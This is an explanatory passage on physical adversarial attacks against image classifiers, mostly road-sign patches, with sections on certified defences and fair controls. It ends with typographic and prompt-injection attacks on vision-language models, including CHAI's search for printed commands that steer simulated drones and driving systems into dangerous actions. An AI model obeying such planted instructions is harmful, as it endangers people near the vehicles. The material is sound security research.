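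Much of this weakness comes from the training pictures. When Gimaletdinova and colleagues included real photographs of partly hidden signs in training, their own network scored 96% and another, VGG16, scored 99%. Models trained instead on clean signs with squares and stripes pasted over them scored only 55–82% on real photographs. Artificial blocks may therefore show only roughly what effect a hand would have.

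Models that describe a picture in words also lose accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered parts of 30 British signs and asked four systems built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what each sign meant. Some covers were randomly placed rectangles, and others extended up from the bottom edge. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a stricter check required the answer to mean the same as a human-written reference. The percentages in the table, calculated from the paper's counts, combine all four systems and both kinds of cover.

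| Share of the sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Answers scoring above 7 and matching the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

The systems often failed even on fully visible signs, so the drop in their scores is more informative than the scores themselves. Scores fell more slowly when the cover rose from the bottom, because the text and symbols that distinguish the signs were mostly near the top. A hand holding the bottom edge of such a sign should therefore lower scores less than one across the middle.

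### Separating the cover from the pattern

A plain cover can cause errors, so a fair test has to compare the adversarial patch with a harmless one. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes such a test on toy cars. The printed patch switched the detector's label 95.9% of the time, and a patch of random pixels with the same size and shape did so 3.7% of the time. The pattern was clearly responsible for the switch, though a random patch is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

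Schack and colleagues used random noise in the same way when they enlarged their local patch. They accepted a result only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the computed patch. At 7 centimetres square, the computed patch lowered the confidence for a bottle to almost zero but left the confidence for a tennis racket at 0.86. At 16 centimetres, even the noise patch hid too much of the bottle and the plant for a valid measurement.

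*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) builds this control into the success rate. The test uses models that draw a box around a person, and first places a plain grey patch on each picture. It then computes:

conditional success rate = (pictures on which the adversarial patch causes a failure but the grey patch does not) ÷ (pictures on which the grey patch does not cause a failure)

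Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, the grey patch causes 30 failures and the adversarial patch causes 65, including the same 30. The ordinary success rate is 65%. Subtracting the grey patch's failures gives 35%, which is too low because the total still includes the 30 pictures that could not show any effect of the pattern. The conditional rate leaves those pictures out, giving 35 failures in 70 pictures, or 50%. For a handheld sign, the equivalent control is a clean sign with a hand in the same place.

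### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

Some defences cover parts of the picture on purpose. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, designed one that works with any classifier and doesn't need to know where the patch is. It does need an upper limit on the patch's size, which determines the size of the covers, or *masks*:

mask width = patch width + step between masks − 1

For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the picture's area), a 6-by-6 grid of masks needs a step of 33 pixels, so each mask is 64 pixels wide. At least one of the 36 masks then hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The defence works as follows:

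1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and classify the 36 results.
2. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
3. If they disagree, find the majority label and list every mask that gave a different one.
4. Leave one of these dissenting masks in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second cover, and classify the results.
5. If all of these labels agree, output that label. If not, discard the dissenting mask and try the next.
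6. If no dissenting mask passes, output the majority label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". In the first round, the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45" under 34 masks, "Stop" under one that hides the patch, and "Yield" under one that hides much of the lettering. With the "Stop" mask in place, adding any second mask still gives "Stop", so the defence outputs "Stop". With the "Yield" mask in place, one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the label to "Stop". The defence discards "Yield" because the labels disagree.

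The defence is guaranteed to give the right label if one of the masks can hide the whole patch and the classifier labels the *clean* picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. A wrong label can't win in the first round, because the classifier gives the right one when a mask covers the patch. A wrong dissenting label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority is wrong, the mask over the patch is among the dissenters, and its label passes the second round. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

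*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that meet these conditions. The table gives the results for Xiang and colleagues' best version, which uses a Vision Transformer as its classifier.

| Pictures | Largest patch | Clean accuracy without the defence | Clean accuracy with it | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% of the picture | 84.8% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
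| ImageNet | 3% | 84.8% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point in these tests. The certified figures also show how well a good classifier tolerates covers. On ImageNet, the classifier labelled 62.1% of the pictures correctly under every pair of 64-pixel masks, about three-quarters of the share it got right with nothing covered. This tolerance comes partly from training. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), PatchCleanser fine-tunes its classifier on pictures with pieces cut out.

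The size limit is a serious restriction for road signs. If the crop fits a 76-centimetre stop sign tightly, a patch covering 3% of the crop is about 13 centimetres square. A poster covers the whole sign, so a mask that removed it would leave nothing to read. Several stickers are also harder to defend against than one. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch of 2% and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. Xiang and colleagues did not test on a traffic-sign dataset.

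The full version of the defence is also slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per picture, long enough for a camera to record 20 frames. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. The researchers suggest running the defence on only some frames of a video or using several processors.

### Minority Reports and later defences

The earlier Minority Reports defence, by McCoyd and colleagues, also slides a grey square across the picture. The square is two pixels wider than the largest expected patch and moves one pixel at a time, so a 3-by-3 block of neighbouring positions always hides the patch completely. If the classifier gives one label at all nine positions in one block and a different label at all nine in another, the software reports an attack. It does not choose between the two labels, so an attacker can still stop the system from reading the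 sign.

The full version replaces strict agreement with a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while a lower one gave 78.8% and 77.6%. "Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in PatchCleanser, because detecting the attack counts as a success. McCoyd and colleagues found the defence extremely ineffective unless the classifier was trained on partly covered pictures.

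Later work has mostly extended PatchCleanser. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the two rounds of masking to a network's intermediate results as well as to the picture, in a design that trades robustness and accuracy against computing time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the masking to classifiers that give one picture several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that give only one.

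Another defence is to strengthen the evidence for the correct label. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) computed a border that surrounds a sign without covering it and makes its true label easier to recognise. Across attacks and natural disturbances such as snow, accuracy was on average over 20% higher than with earlier methods of this kind. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) instead redesigned the signs' symbols and colours. Combined with training on attacked pictures, the new designs raised accuracy under attack by up to 25%. A stronger symbol might also help when a hand covers part of the sign, but these studies tested attacks and weather instead.

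### Training a pattern to tolerate a cover

An attacker can prepare for a hand by covering random parts of the pattern during the calculation. This adds one more random choice to expectation over transformation:

maximise over x′: average over views t and covers m of log P(target label | t(m·x′))

The cover m is 0 where it hides the pattern and 1 elsewhere. A pattern that depends on one small area works badly when that area is covered, so the calculation tends to spread the effect out. In the invented example at the start, the sticker needs a score above 6 to beat "Stop". To keep working with any half covered, it would need a score above 6 from whichever half is left, so the whole sticker would need more than 12 from the same area.

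*T-SEA* (2022), an attack on detectors, also has a step that sometimes hides a randomly placed square of the patch, so that the attack doesn't rely too much on one area. A solid square resembles a hand over the patch more than scattered pixels do, but the step was meant to help the patch transfer to other models.

Chen and colleagues measured tolerance to missing pixels directly. They hid a random 50% or 75% of the pixels while computing patches that filled 7% of the picture, then ran their own defence, which replaced the same share of pixels. With half the pixels replaced, 28% to about 60% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the collection of pictures, compared with 2–13% for ordinary patches. However, the ImageNet patch was less effective without the defence, succeeding on 76.8% of pictures, compared with 99% for an ordinary one. With 75% of the pixels hidden, the calculation made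 no progress and the success rate stayed close to zero.

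## Why a hand near the sign changes nothing and a placed patch does

Waving a hand beside a road sign usually doesn't change a classifier's output, but a smaller printed patch can make the same classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The hand is often outside the image the classifier receives. When it is inside, training has usually made the classifier fairly tolerant of irrelevant objects, and the hand, unlike the patch, isn't designed to favour a wrong label.

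### A hand outside the crop

A sign classifier receives only the contents of the box around the sign. If the box leaves a border of 10% of the sign's width on every side, the border around a 76-centimetre stop sign is 7.6 centimetres wide, so a hand 10 centimetres from the sign is outside the box. A 9-centimetre-wide hand that extends across the border covers about 8 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 input, or less than 1%. With a sign printed on A4 paper, the same hand would cover about 30 pixels, or 3%, because it is larger relative to the sign.

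Fingers near the edge can also affect the classifier indirectly. If they slightly shift the detector's box, the classifier receives a different crop, and poor crops cause some errors on their own.

A detector receives the whole frame, including the hand, but the hand's distance from the sign still matters. Schack and colleagues pasted a digital copy of their global patch at many positions in an indoor scene and recorded the detector's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch suppressed the detection when it was close, but had no effect once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's box. They note that this distance depends on the sizes of the patch and the object and on the scene's resolution. Since this patch was designed to disturb detection of objects elsewhere in the image, an ordinary hand at the same distance should have even less effect.

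### Clutter in the training photographs

Some classifiers take the whole, uncropped picture as input, including a hand anywhere in view. They learn from photographs that often contain several objects but have only one correct label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence, despite the notebook. When the researchers put a sticker with a computed pattern on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

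Brown and colleagues believe that training teaches a network to find the most *salient* object, the one that stands out most, and that the computed patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. This would explain why the classifier ignored the notebook but not the sticker. Their experiments don't test this belief directly.

Sign classifiers train on less clutter because the sign fills most of each crop. LISA-CNN also has no label for a hand, since all 17 of its labels are signs. A hand in the image can only change the scores of different signs.

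How well a classifier tolerates a cover depends heavily on its training pictures, as the tests of ordinary signs behind branches and billboards showed. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a similar effect for German signs covered by pairs of masks from the PatchCleanser defence. With the original method, the classifiers read only 1.7–4.8% of the signs correctly under every pair of masks. Training on signs covered by random pairs, placed more often near the centre, raised this to 53.5–60.0%.

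The low starting figures also mean that, for more than 95% of the signs, at least one pair of plain masks caused an error. According to the paper, a small central symbol, such as the digits of a speed limit, determines a sign's class, and one mask can hide it completely. A hand over the digits is therefore much harder for the classifier than a hand beside the sign.

### Pixels that add up and pixels that cancel

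The third reason is easiest to see in a *linear* classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For two labels, the effect of changing the picture is:

change in the wrong label's lead = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is the change in pixel i, and wᵢ is the weight of that pixel for the wrong label minus its weight for the right one. The wrong label's lead is negative while the classifier is correct, and the label flips when the lead rises above zero.

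A square of 50 by 50 pixels has 2,500 pixels. Suppose every pixel has a weight of +1 or −1 and can become one unit brighter or darker. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel weighted +1 and darkens each pixel weighted −1. Each pixel's change multiplied by its weight is then +1, so the wrong label gains 2,500 units.

If the changes are random instead, about half the products are +1 and half are −1, so they nearly cancel. The total's typical size is the square root of the number of pixels, √2,500 = 50, and it is as likely to favor the right label as the wrong one. The square of the total averages 2,500 because each pixel's product has a square of 1 and the cross terms between different pixels average to zero.

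A pattern between these extremes can still be strong:

| Share of pixels that favour the wrong label | Gain for the wrong label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 50 |
| 60% | 500 |
| 80% | 1,500 |
| 100% | 2,500 |

If the right label leads by 500 units, a pattern can overcome that lead when just 60% of its pixels push the result towards the wrong label. Random changes have less than one chance in a billion billion of adding up to 500 units, which is ten times their typical total. Because 60% is enough, a computed patch can lose some of its pixels to blur, printing errors or a finger and still work.

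The advantage grows with the number of pixels. With 100 pixels, the computed total is 100 and the typical random total is 10, a ratio of 10. With 2,500 pixels, the ratio is 50.

### The general result

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already drawn a clear distinction between random noise and adversarial changes, and worked out their theory for linear and quadratic classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to general nonlinear classifiers. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and compared the smallest change that flips the label in the best direction with the smallest one that does so in a random direction:

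smallest random change ≈ √d × smallest adversarial change

Here d is the number of values in the picture, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. For the ImageNet networks tested, √d is about 400. A sign classifier with a 32-by-32 colour input has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Classifiers with small inputs therefore have less of this protection against random changes.

The formula requires the *decision boundary*, the surface where two labels have equal scores, to be nearly flat close to the picture. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature using the largest ball that fits on either side and touches it at a given point. This ball is smaller where the boundary bends more sharply. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball over the whole boundary, so a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, has a curvature of zero. They couldn't measure the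 curvature of real networks reliably in so many dimensions, but the boundaries looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where the regions of several labels met.

They also analysed a case between random and adversarial changes, which they call *semi-random* noise. The researcher picks m directions at random and then searches for the best change that uses only those directions:

smallest semi-random change ≈ √(d ÷ m) × smallest adversarial change

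An attacker who can choose freely among just 1% of the directions needs a change only 10 times as large as an unrestricted attacker would.

To check this, Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 pictures each, varying m from all the directions to 1% of them. The measured changes averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size. This strongly supports the semi-random formula, though the table of results stops at 1% and does not include purely random noise. All three kinds of change could make a network classify a single picture of a cauliflower as an artichoke, but only the random noise was clearly visible.

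A patch resembles the semi-random case because the attacker can choose freely within a restricted area. A 10-by-10 patch on a 32-by-32 input contains about a tenth of the values, so the formula would require a change about 3.2 times as large as one spread over the whole picture. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes random directions, whereas a patch is a group of neighbouring pixels whose location may be much more or much less important than average.

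### Where the simple sum breaks down

Real networks are nonlinear, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and a strong response in one part of the network may stop growing or block another. The results of Fawzi and colleagues also concern the *smallest* change that flips a label, while a patch replaces every pixel it covers and may change the picture far more. The formula explains why choosing the pixels gives such an advantage, but it can't predict how often a particular printed patch will succeed.

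A hand also differs from random noise in that its neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Suppose the same 2,500 pixels are divided into 25 blocks of 100, and all the weights within a block have the same sign. A dark hand lowers every pixel by one unit. Each block then contributes +100 or −100, so the typical total is √25 × 100 = 500, ten times the total for random noise. A computed patch would still reach 2,500.

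| Change to the 2,500 pixels | Typical size of the effect, weights mixed pixel by pixel | Typical size of the effect, weights in blocks of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50 | 50 |
| Uniform darkening | 50 | 500 |
| Computed pattern | 2,500 | 2,500 |

So a plain object can have a large effect if the network responds to broad areas of light and dark. The invented example exaggerates how regular the weights are, but it shows that we can't assume a hand's changes to the image cancel as random ones do. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the theory to noise in only a few pixels and to noise that is correlated between pixels. Neither describes a hand, which has a particular shape, sharp edges and a shadow, and may cover the part of the sign that carries its meaning.

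Whether a hand changes the classification also depends on the correct label's margin over the others. When that margin is small, a slight shift toward another label is enough to cause an error, and almost any object might produce that shift.

### Computed patches against other objects

In the best-known control, Brown and colleagues compared their computed "toaster" patches with an ordinary picture of a toaster. They digitally placed each one at random positions in randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each size. The patches and the toaster picture covered the same range of sizes.

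They computed the patches in three ways. One patch targeted a single network, and another targeted five networks at once, with its success averaged over all five. For a transfer attack, they computed a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. All were far more effective than the real toaster at getting the label "toaster". A patch forced to look like a tie-dye pattern kept much of its effectiveness.

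A toaster picture is a demanding control for a targeted attack because it contains real evidence for the target label. If even that usually fails to replace the original label, then the size, contrast and position of an inserted object are not enough to explain why the computed patch works. But the test measured only how often the classifier's output was "toaster", so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary object, such as a hand, would cause some other error. The researchers also didn't test a blank or shuffled patch.

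The earlier tests of detectors on people and on toy cars also support this. In both, covering the object with a patch of random noise, used as a control, had far less effect than covering it with a computed patch.

The starting point of the attack calculation can serve as a further control for road signs. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) starts its stop-sign stickers as random noise inside the same small rectangles that Eykholt and colleagues used, then adjusts the pixels step by step. Before the first step, the stickers already have their final shape and position but no adversarial pattern. Recording the classifier's output then and again after the last step would take almost no extra work and would separate the effect of the pattern from that of the stickers themselves.

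A control in the same position is especially important for strong attacks. *The Outline of Deception* notes that patches designed for maximum effect often cover a sign's main content. If a patch hides the digits of a speed limit, some of its success may come from hiding them, and comparing the patched sign with a clean one can't show how much.

### Why the position matters

While developing RP2, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that moving the mask, the area where the stickers may go, changed how well the attack worked. They suggest that a sign has strong and weak features from the classifier's point of view, and they used the calculation itself to look for the weak ones:

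1. Allow changes anywhere on the sign, with a size penalty that adds up the absolute change in every pixel (the *L1* penalty).
2. Look at where the remaining changes are concentrated.
3. Restrict the mask to those regions and compute the pattern again, this time with a penalty based on the squares of the changes (the *L2* penalty).

The L1 penalty concentrates the changes in a few places. Suppose the attacker needs to add 3 to the wrong label's score, and changing pixel A by one unit adds 3, while changing pixel B by one unit adds 1. The L1 penalty is smallest when the attacker changes A by 1 and leaves B alone, which gives a penalty of 1. The L2 penalty for that change is also 1, but it falls to √(0.9² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 if the attacker changes A by 0.9 and B by 0.3. The L1 result therefore identifies A as the sensitive pixel more clearly than the L2 result does.

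This procedure produced successful stickers, but Eykholt and colleagues give no figures for the same stickers in other places, so we don't know how much the search contributed. Brown and colleagues mention an extreme case from other work, in which changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 picture fooled a classifier on most pictures. That attack was untargeted, and the attacker chose the pixel and its new colour separately for each picture.

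### Plain stickers in carefully chosen places

A sticker can cause errors even without a computed pattern if the attacker searches for the right place. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, placed plain black or white rectangles on Street View pictures of three American signs. They tried 100 sizes, with heights and widths from 5% to 50% of the sign's size in steps of 5%. For each size, they searched exhaustively for the single position on all three signs that gave LISA-CNN the highest average confidence in wrong labels. The table shows the best result for a single sticker of each colour.

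| Sign | Clean | Black sticker | White sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop, 85% | Pedestrian Crossing, 87% | Speed Limit 25, 38% |
| Yield | Yield, 89% | Pedestrian Crossing, 65% | Yield |
| Merge | Merge, 77% | Pedestrian Crossing, 88% | Pedestrian Crossing, 90% |

The best black sticker was large, at 40% of the sign's size in one direction and 50% in the other. The averages for the different sticker sizes cover three signs and count a correctly labelled sign as zero. The best white sticker's figures confirm this, since its average of 42.8% is the sum of 37.8% and 90.5% divided by three. An average above 66.7% therefore means that all three signs were misread. Eleven of the 100 black sizes exceeded that level, the smallest being 25% by 50% of the sign's size.

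Some much smaller stickers probably fooled LISA-CNN on one sign. With a white strip measuring 5% by 20%, about 1% of a square drawn around the sign, the average confidence in the wrong label was about 29.5% across the signs. The simplest explanation is that LISA-CNN misread only the Merge sign, with a confidence of about 89%, since larger white stickers also fooled it most easily on that sign.

These results weaken the claim that an attack needs a computed pattern. The attacker still has to compute the sticker's size, colour and position, but needs only the classifier's outputs to do so. Etim and Szefer don't report how many positions failed, so we can't tell from their results how likely a randomly placed sticker is to cause an error. They also tested only one classifier on three digital pictures, without a printed sticker or a moving camera.

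The pedestrian label appears in nearly every error in their results, and they say they don't know why. A black rectangle might resemble the black figure on that sign, but white stickers often produced the same label. This tendency complicates comparisons, since an attack aimed at "Pedestrian Crossing" might appear to succeed because of its pattern when a plain sticker would have had the same effect.

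### Leaves and shadows

Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, ran a similar search with pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves on five signs. The software varied the leaf's position, its rotation in steps of 45°, and how much of the sign it covered (from about 10% to 50%). It kept the combination that made LISA-CNN most confident in a wrong label.

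| Sign | Leaves that caused an error | Highest confidence in a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 3 of 3 | 97% |
| Pedestrian Crossing | 3 of 3 | 82% |
| Turn Right | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Stop | 1 of 3 | 59% |
| Yield | 0 of 3 | No error |

The search found a placement that fooled the classifier for 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf. For the other five, the classifier kept the correct label at every position, size and rotation tried. One bad placement out of many was enough to count as a success, and Etim and Szefer did not test leaves in random places, so the results show that a leaf can fool the classifier but not that it is likely to.

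Shadows don't cover the sign at all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulated a triangular shadow by reducing the lightness of part of a sign while leaving its other colour values alone. In a sample of real photographs with shadows, the shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of the unshaded ones. The attack looked for the triangle that lowered the classifier's confidence in the true label the most, using *particle swarm optimisation*:

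1. Start with a group of random triangles and ask the classifier to label the sign with each one.
2. Remember the best triangle that each member of the group has found, and the best found by the whole group.
3. Move every triangle's corners towards a combination of these two, and classify the results.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the search reaches its limit, then start again with new triangles if it has failed.

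| Lightness left in the shadow | LISA-CNN: success rate | LISA-CNN: average queries | GTSRB-CNN: success rate | GTSRB-CNN: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 27 | 97% | 98 |
| 43% | 98% | 91 | 90% | 127 |
| 70% | 73% | 293 | 67% | 343 |

At the average shadow strength, a successful attack on LISA-CNN needed an average of 91 *queries*, or requests to the classifier, even though the search improves its guesses as it goes. This suggests that most shadows in most places don't change the label, though a few difficult signs could account for much of the average. The success rates are calculated over all the test pictures, including any that the classifier misread without a shadow.

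For a physical test, Zhong and colleagues searched for a shadow under random changes in brightness, perspective, blur and shadow strength, then cast it on a real sign. They report that it misled a moving camera more than 95% of the time, so a well-chosen shadow can still work after some movement. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) repeats the search on Street View pictures and recalculates the sign's outline for each one, because the sign's shape in the picture changes with the camera's angle.

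### Turning and shifting the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured chance and search side by side. They rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, with no patch or other object. In one test, each picture got a single random change. In another, the researchers drew ten random changes and kept the worst. In a third, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 rotations and 25 shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers. (MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.)

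| Pictures | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, one random change lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the full search lowered it by 45. On CIFAR-10, one random change lowered accuracy by 32 points. Ordinary movement therefore changes a classifier's answer fairly often. The errors continued when the researchers added a black border that kept the whole picture in view, so cropping doesn't fully explain them.

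Some pictures were much easier to misclassify than others. In CIFAR-10, 20% of pictures were classified correctly under all ten random changes. If every picture had the same 61% chance of being classified correctly under each change, independently of the others, only about 0.7% would have passed all ten. Most pictures failed under only a few of the 775 changes, but a significant minority failed under a fifth or more. The angles that caused errors were scattered among angles that didn't, as in some of the stop-sign tests.

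Using the gradient to search for a rotation and shift that would fool the classifier was much less effective than guessing. CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 62.7% after 200 gradient steps, compared with 20.1% for the worst of ten random changes. Engstrom and colleagues think the gradient search gets stuck because the classifier's error has many small peaks as a picture turns or shifts. Someone who waves a sign at a webcam and watches for a wrong label is guessing in the same way.

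Results from training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures support the earlier point about clutter. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under one random change from 60.9% to 90.9%, nearly as high as on unchanged pictures, and accuracy under the full search from 2.8% to 58.9%. A classifier can learn to cope with almost all random rotations and shifts and still fail on many of those found by a search. On ImageNet, the training helped much less, raising accuracy from 63.4% to 68.6% under one random change and from 31.4% to 32.9% under the search.

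These tests didn't use road signs. A handheld sign can easily rotate by 30° in the picture, though a bolted one rarely does. If an error appears when someone moves a hand and the sign together, it may come from the sign's new position rather than from the hand.

### A fair test with a hand

A fair comparison needs several versions of the same sign, filmed from the same positions and in the same light. Each version should add one thing to the previous one. The error counts in the table are invented, and are out of 200 hypothetical views in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly.

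| Version | What it adds | Errors in 200 views |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | Nothing | 0 |
| Hand beside the sign | An irrelevant object nearby | 2 |
| Hand over the patch's intended place | A natural cover | 14 |
| Blank patch in that place | A cover with the patch's exact shape | 20 |
| Shuffled patch in that place | The patch's colours and contrast | 24 |
| Computed patch in that place | The computed arrangement | 150 |

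In this example, the hand beside the sign differs from the computed patch in position, covering, colour and pattern, so comparing the two would not separate these effects. The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in how the colours are arranged. If the computed patch also causes an error in every view where the shuffled one did, the arrangement accounts for 126 new errors in the remaining 176 views, or 72%.

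The shuffled pieces have to be large enough for a camera to resolve. If the researchers rearranged individual pixels, the print would blur into an almost uniform colour at a distance, like a blank patch. Cutting the pattern into a 4-by-4 grid and rearranging the 16 squares would preserve larger areas of colour. For a patch 10 centimetres wide on a full-size stop sign, each square would be about one pixel wide in a 32-pixel input. Several arrangements would be better than one, since a single shuffle could be unusually strong or weak by chance.

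If the researchers choose the best of 100 positions for the computed patch, they should also do so for the blank and shuffled patches, and report the results for random positions as well. Otherwise, the test could credit the pattern with errors that a plain sticker would cause in its best position. Testing a hand in 100 exact positions is harder, but several people could each hold a hand in a fixed set of places, some chosen at random and some because they cover the sign's symbol. The hand should be empty, because some models respond to written words, which a held object might carry.

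No published study seems to have used a real hand as the control for a computed patch on a road sign, so the evidence that a hand usually changes nothing is indirect. It comes from tests of noise patches, ordinary objects, plain covers and random movements, and it is much stronger for a hand beside the sign than for one across its symbol.

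## Signs that mislead by their words

Ordinary writing on a sign can also mislead a model. The Decoder reported that CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and text, classified an apple as an iPod when it had a paper note on it with "iPod" written on it. A person would read the note and still see an apple. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated this kind of error, known as a *typographic attack*, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. OpenAI points out that the attack, unlike a computed patch, needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

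CLIP has no fixed set of labels. It converts the picture into a list of numbers, does the same for each candidate label, and chooses the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Because it learned to match pictures with text, a picture of a thing and a picture of its name can produce similar numbers. One unit in the network responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. In another example from Goh and colleagues, the word "iPod" appeared eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a confidence of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

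Words in an image help the model classify it when they are correct. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted a handwritten note with the correct label onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87% to 100%.

### What later models do with a note

Newer *vision-language models* take a picture and a question and write an answer. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested these and CLIP-type models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a handwritten sticky note. For comparison, they digitally covered the writing with the note's own colour, leaving a blank note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

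| Model | Correct with a blank note | Correct with a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP network to process pictures, but the one with the larger language model made far fewer errors. Across the CLIP-type models, larger notes caused more errors.

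A note can also contain an instruction. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew instructions on pictures and made GPT-4V switch to the attacker's task 15.8% of the time. They found that the attack requires a model that is good at reading text and following instructions, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

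Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed printed instructions through smart glasses and tested 12 models, some much newer than those in the table. From straight ahead, the instructions worked on Qwen3-VL-235B 61% of the time and on the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B 27%. Gemini 3 Flash followed them 37% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 9%.

### How CHAI chooses a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead vision-language models that control cars and drones. The group, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, assumed that the attacker knows the instructions the target model has been given but sees only its answers, not its internal values. The search works like this:

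1. Describe the target's task and the attacker's aim to a separate language model, and ask it for a short command.
2. Put the command on a high-contrast sign in a set of pictures, and count how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. Report the score to the language model and ask for a different command, until there is a list of about ten.
4. Draw random combinations of command, letter colour and background colour, and test each one on the pictures.
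5. Make combinations like the most successful ones more likely in the next draw, and repeat.

As a formula, the attacker looks for the sign s that solves:

maximise over s: number of pictures i in which answer(picture i with sign s) = wanted answer

Like expectation over transformation (EOT), the search is for one design that works across many views. But it counts successes instead of averaging log confidences, and it needs no gradient.

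Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with published weights, in three simulated tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops, and the sign was on the crowded one. The second used DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras before it chooses an action. The sign was meant to make it choose a dangerous action, such as driving on while people were crossing. The third used CloudTrack, which looks for a described vehicle from the air, and the sign was meant to make it mistake an ordinary car for a police car. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on pictures not used in the search.

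| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
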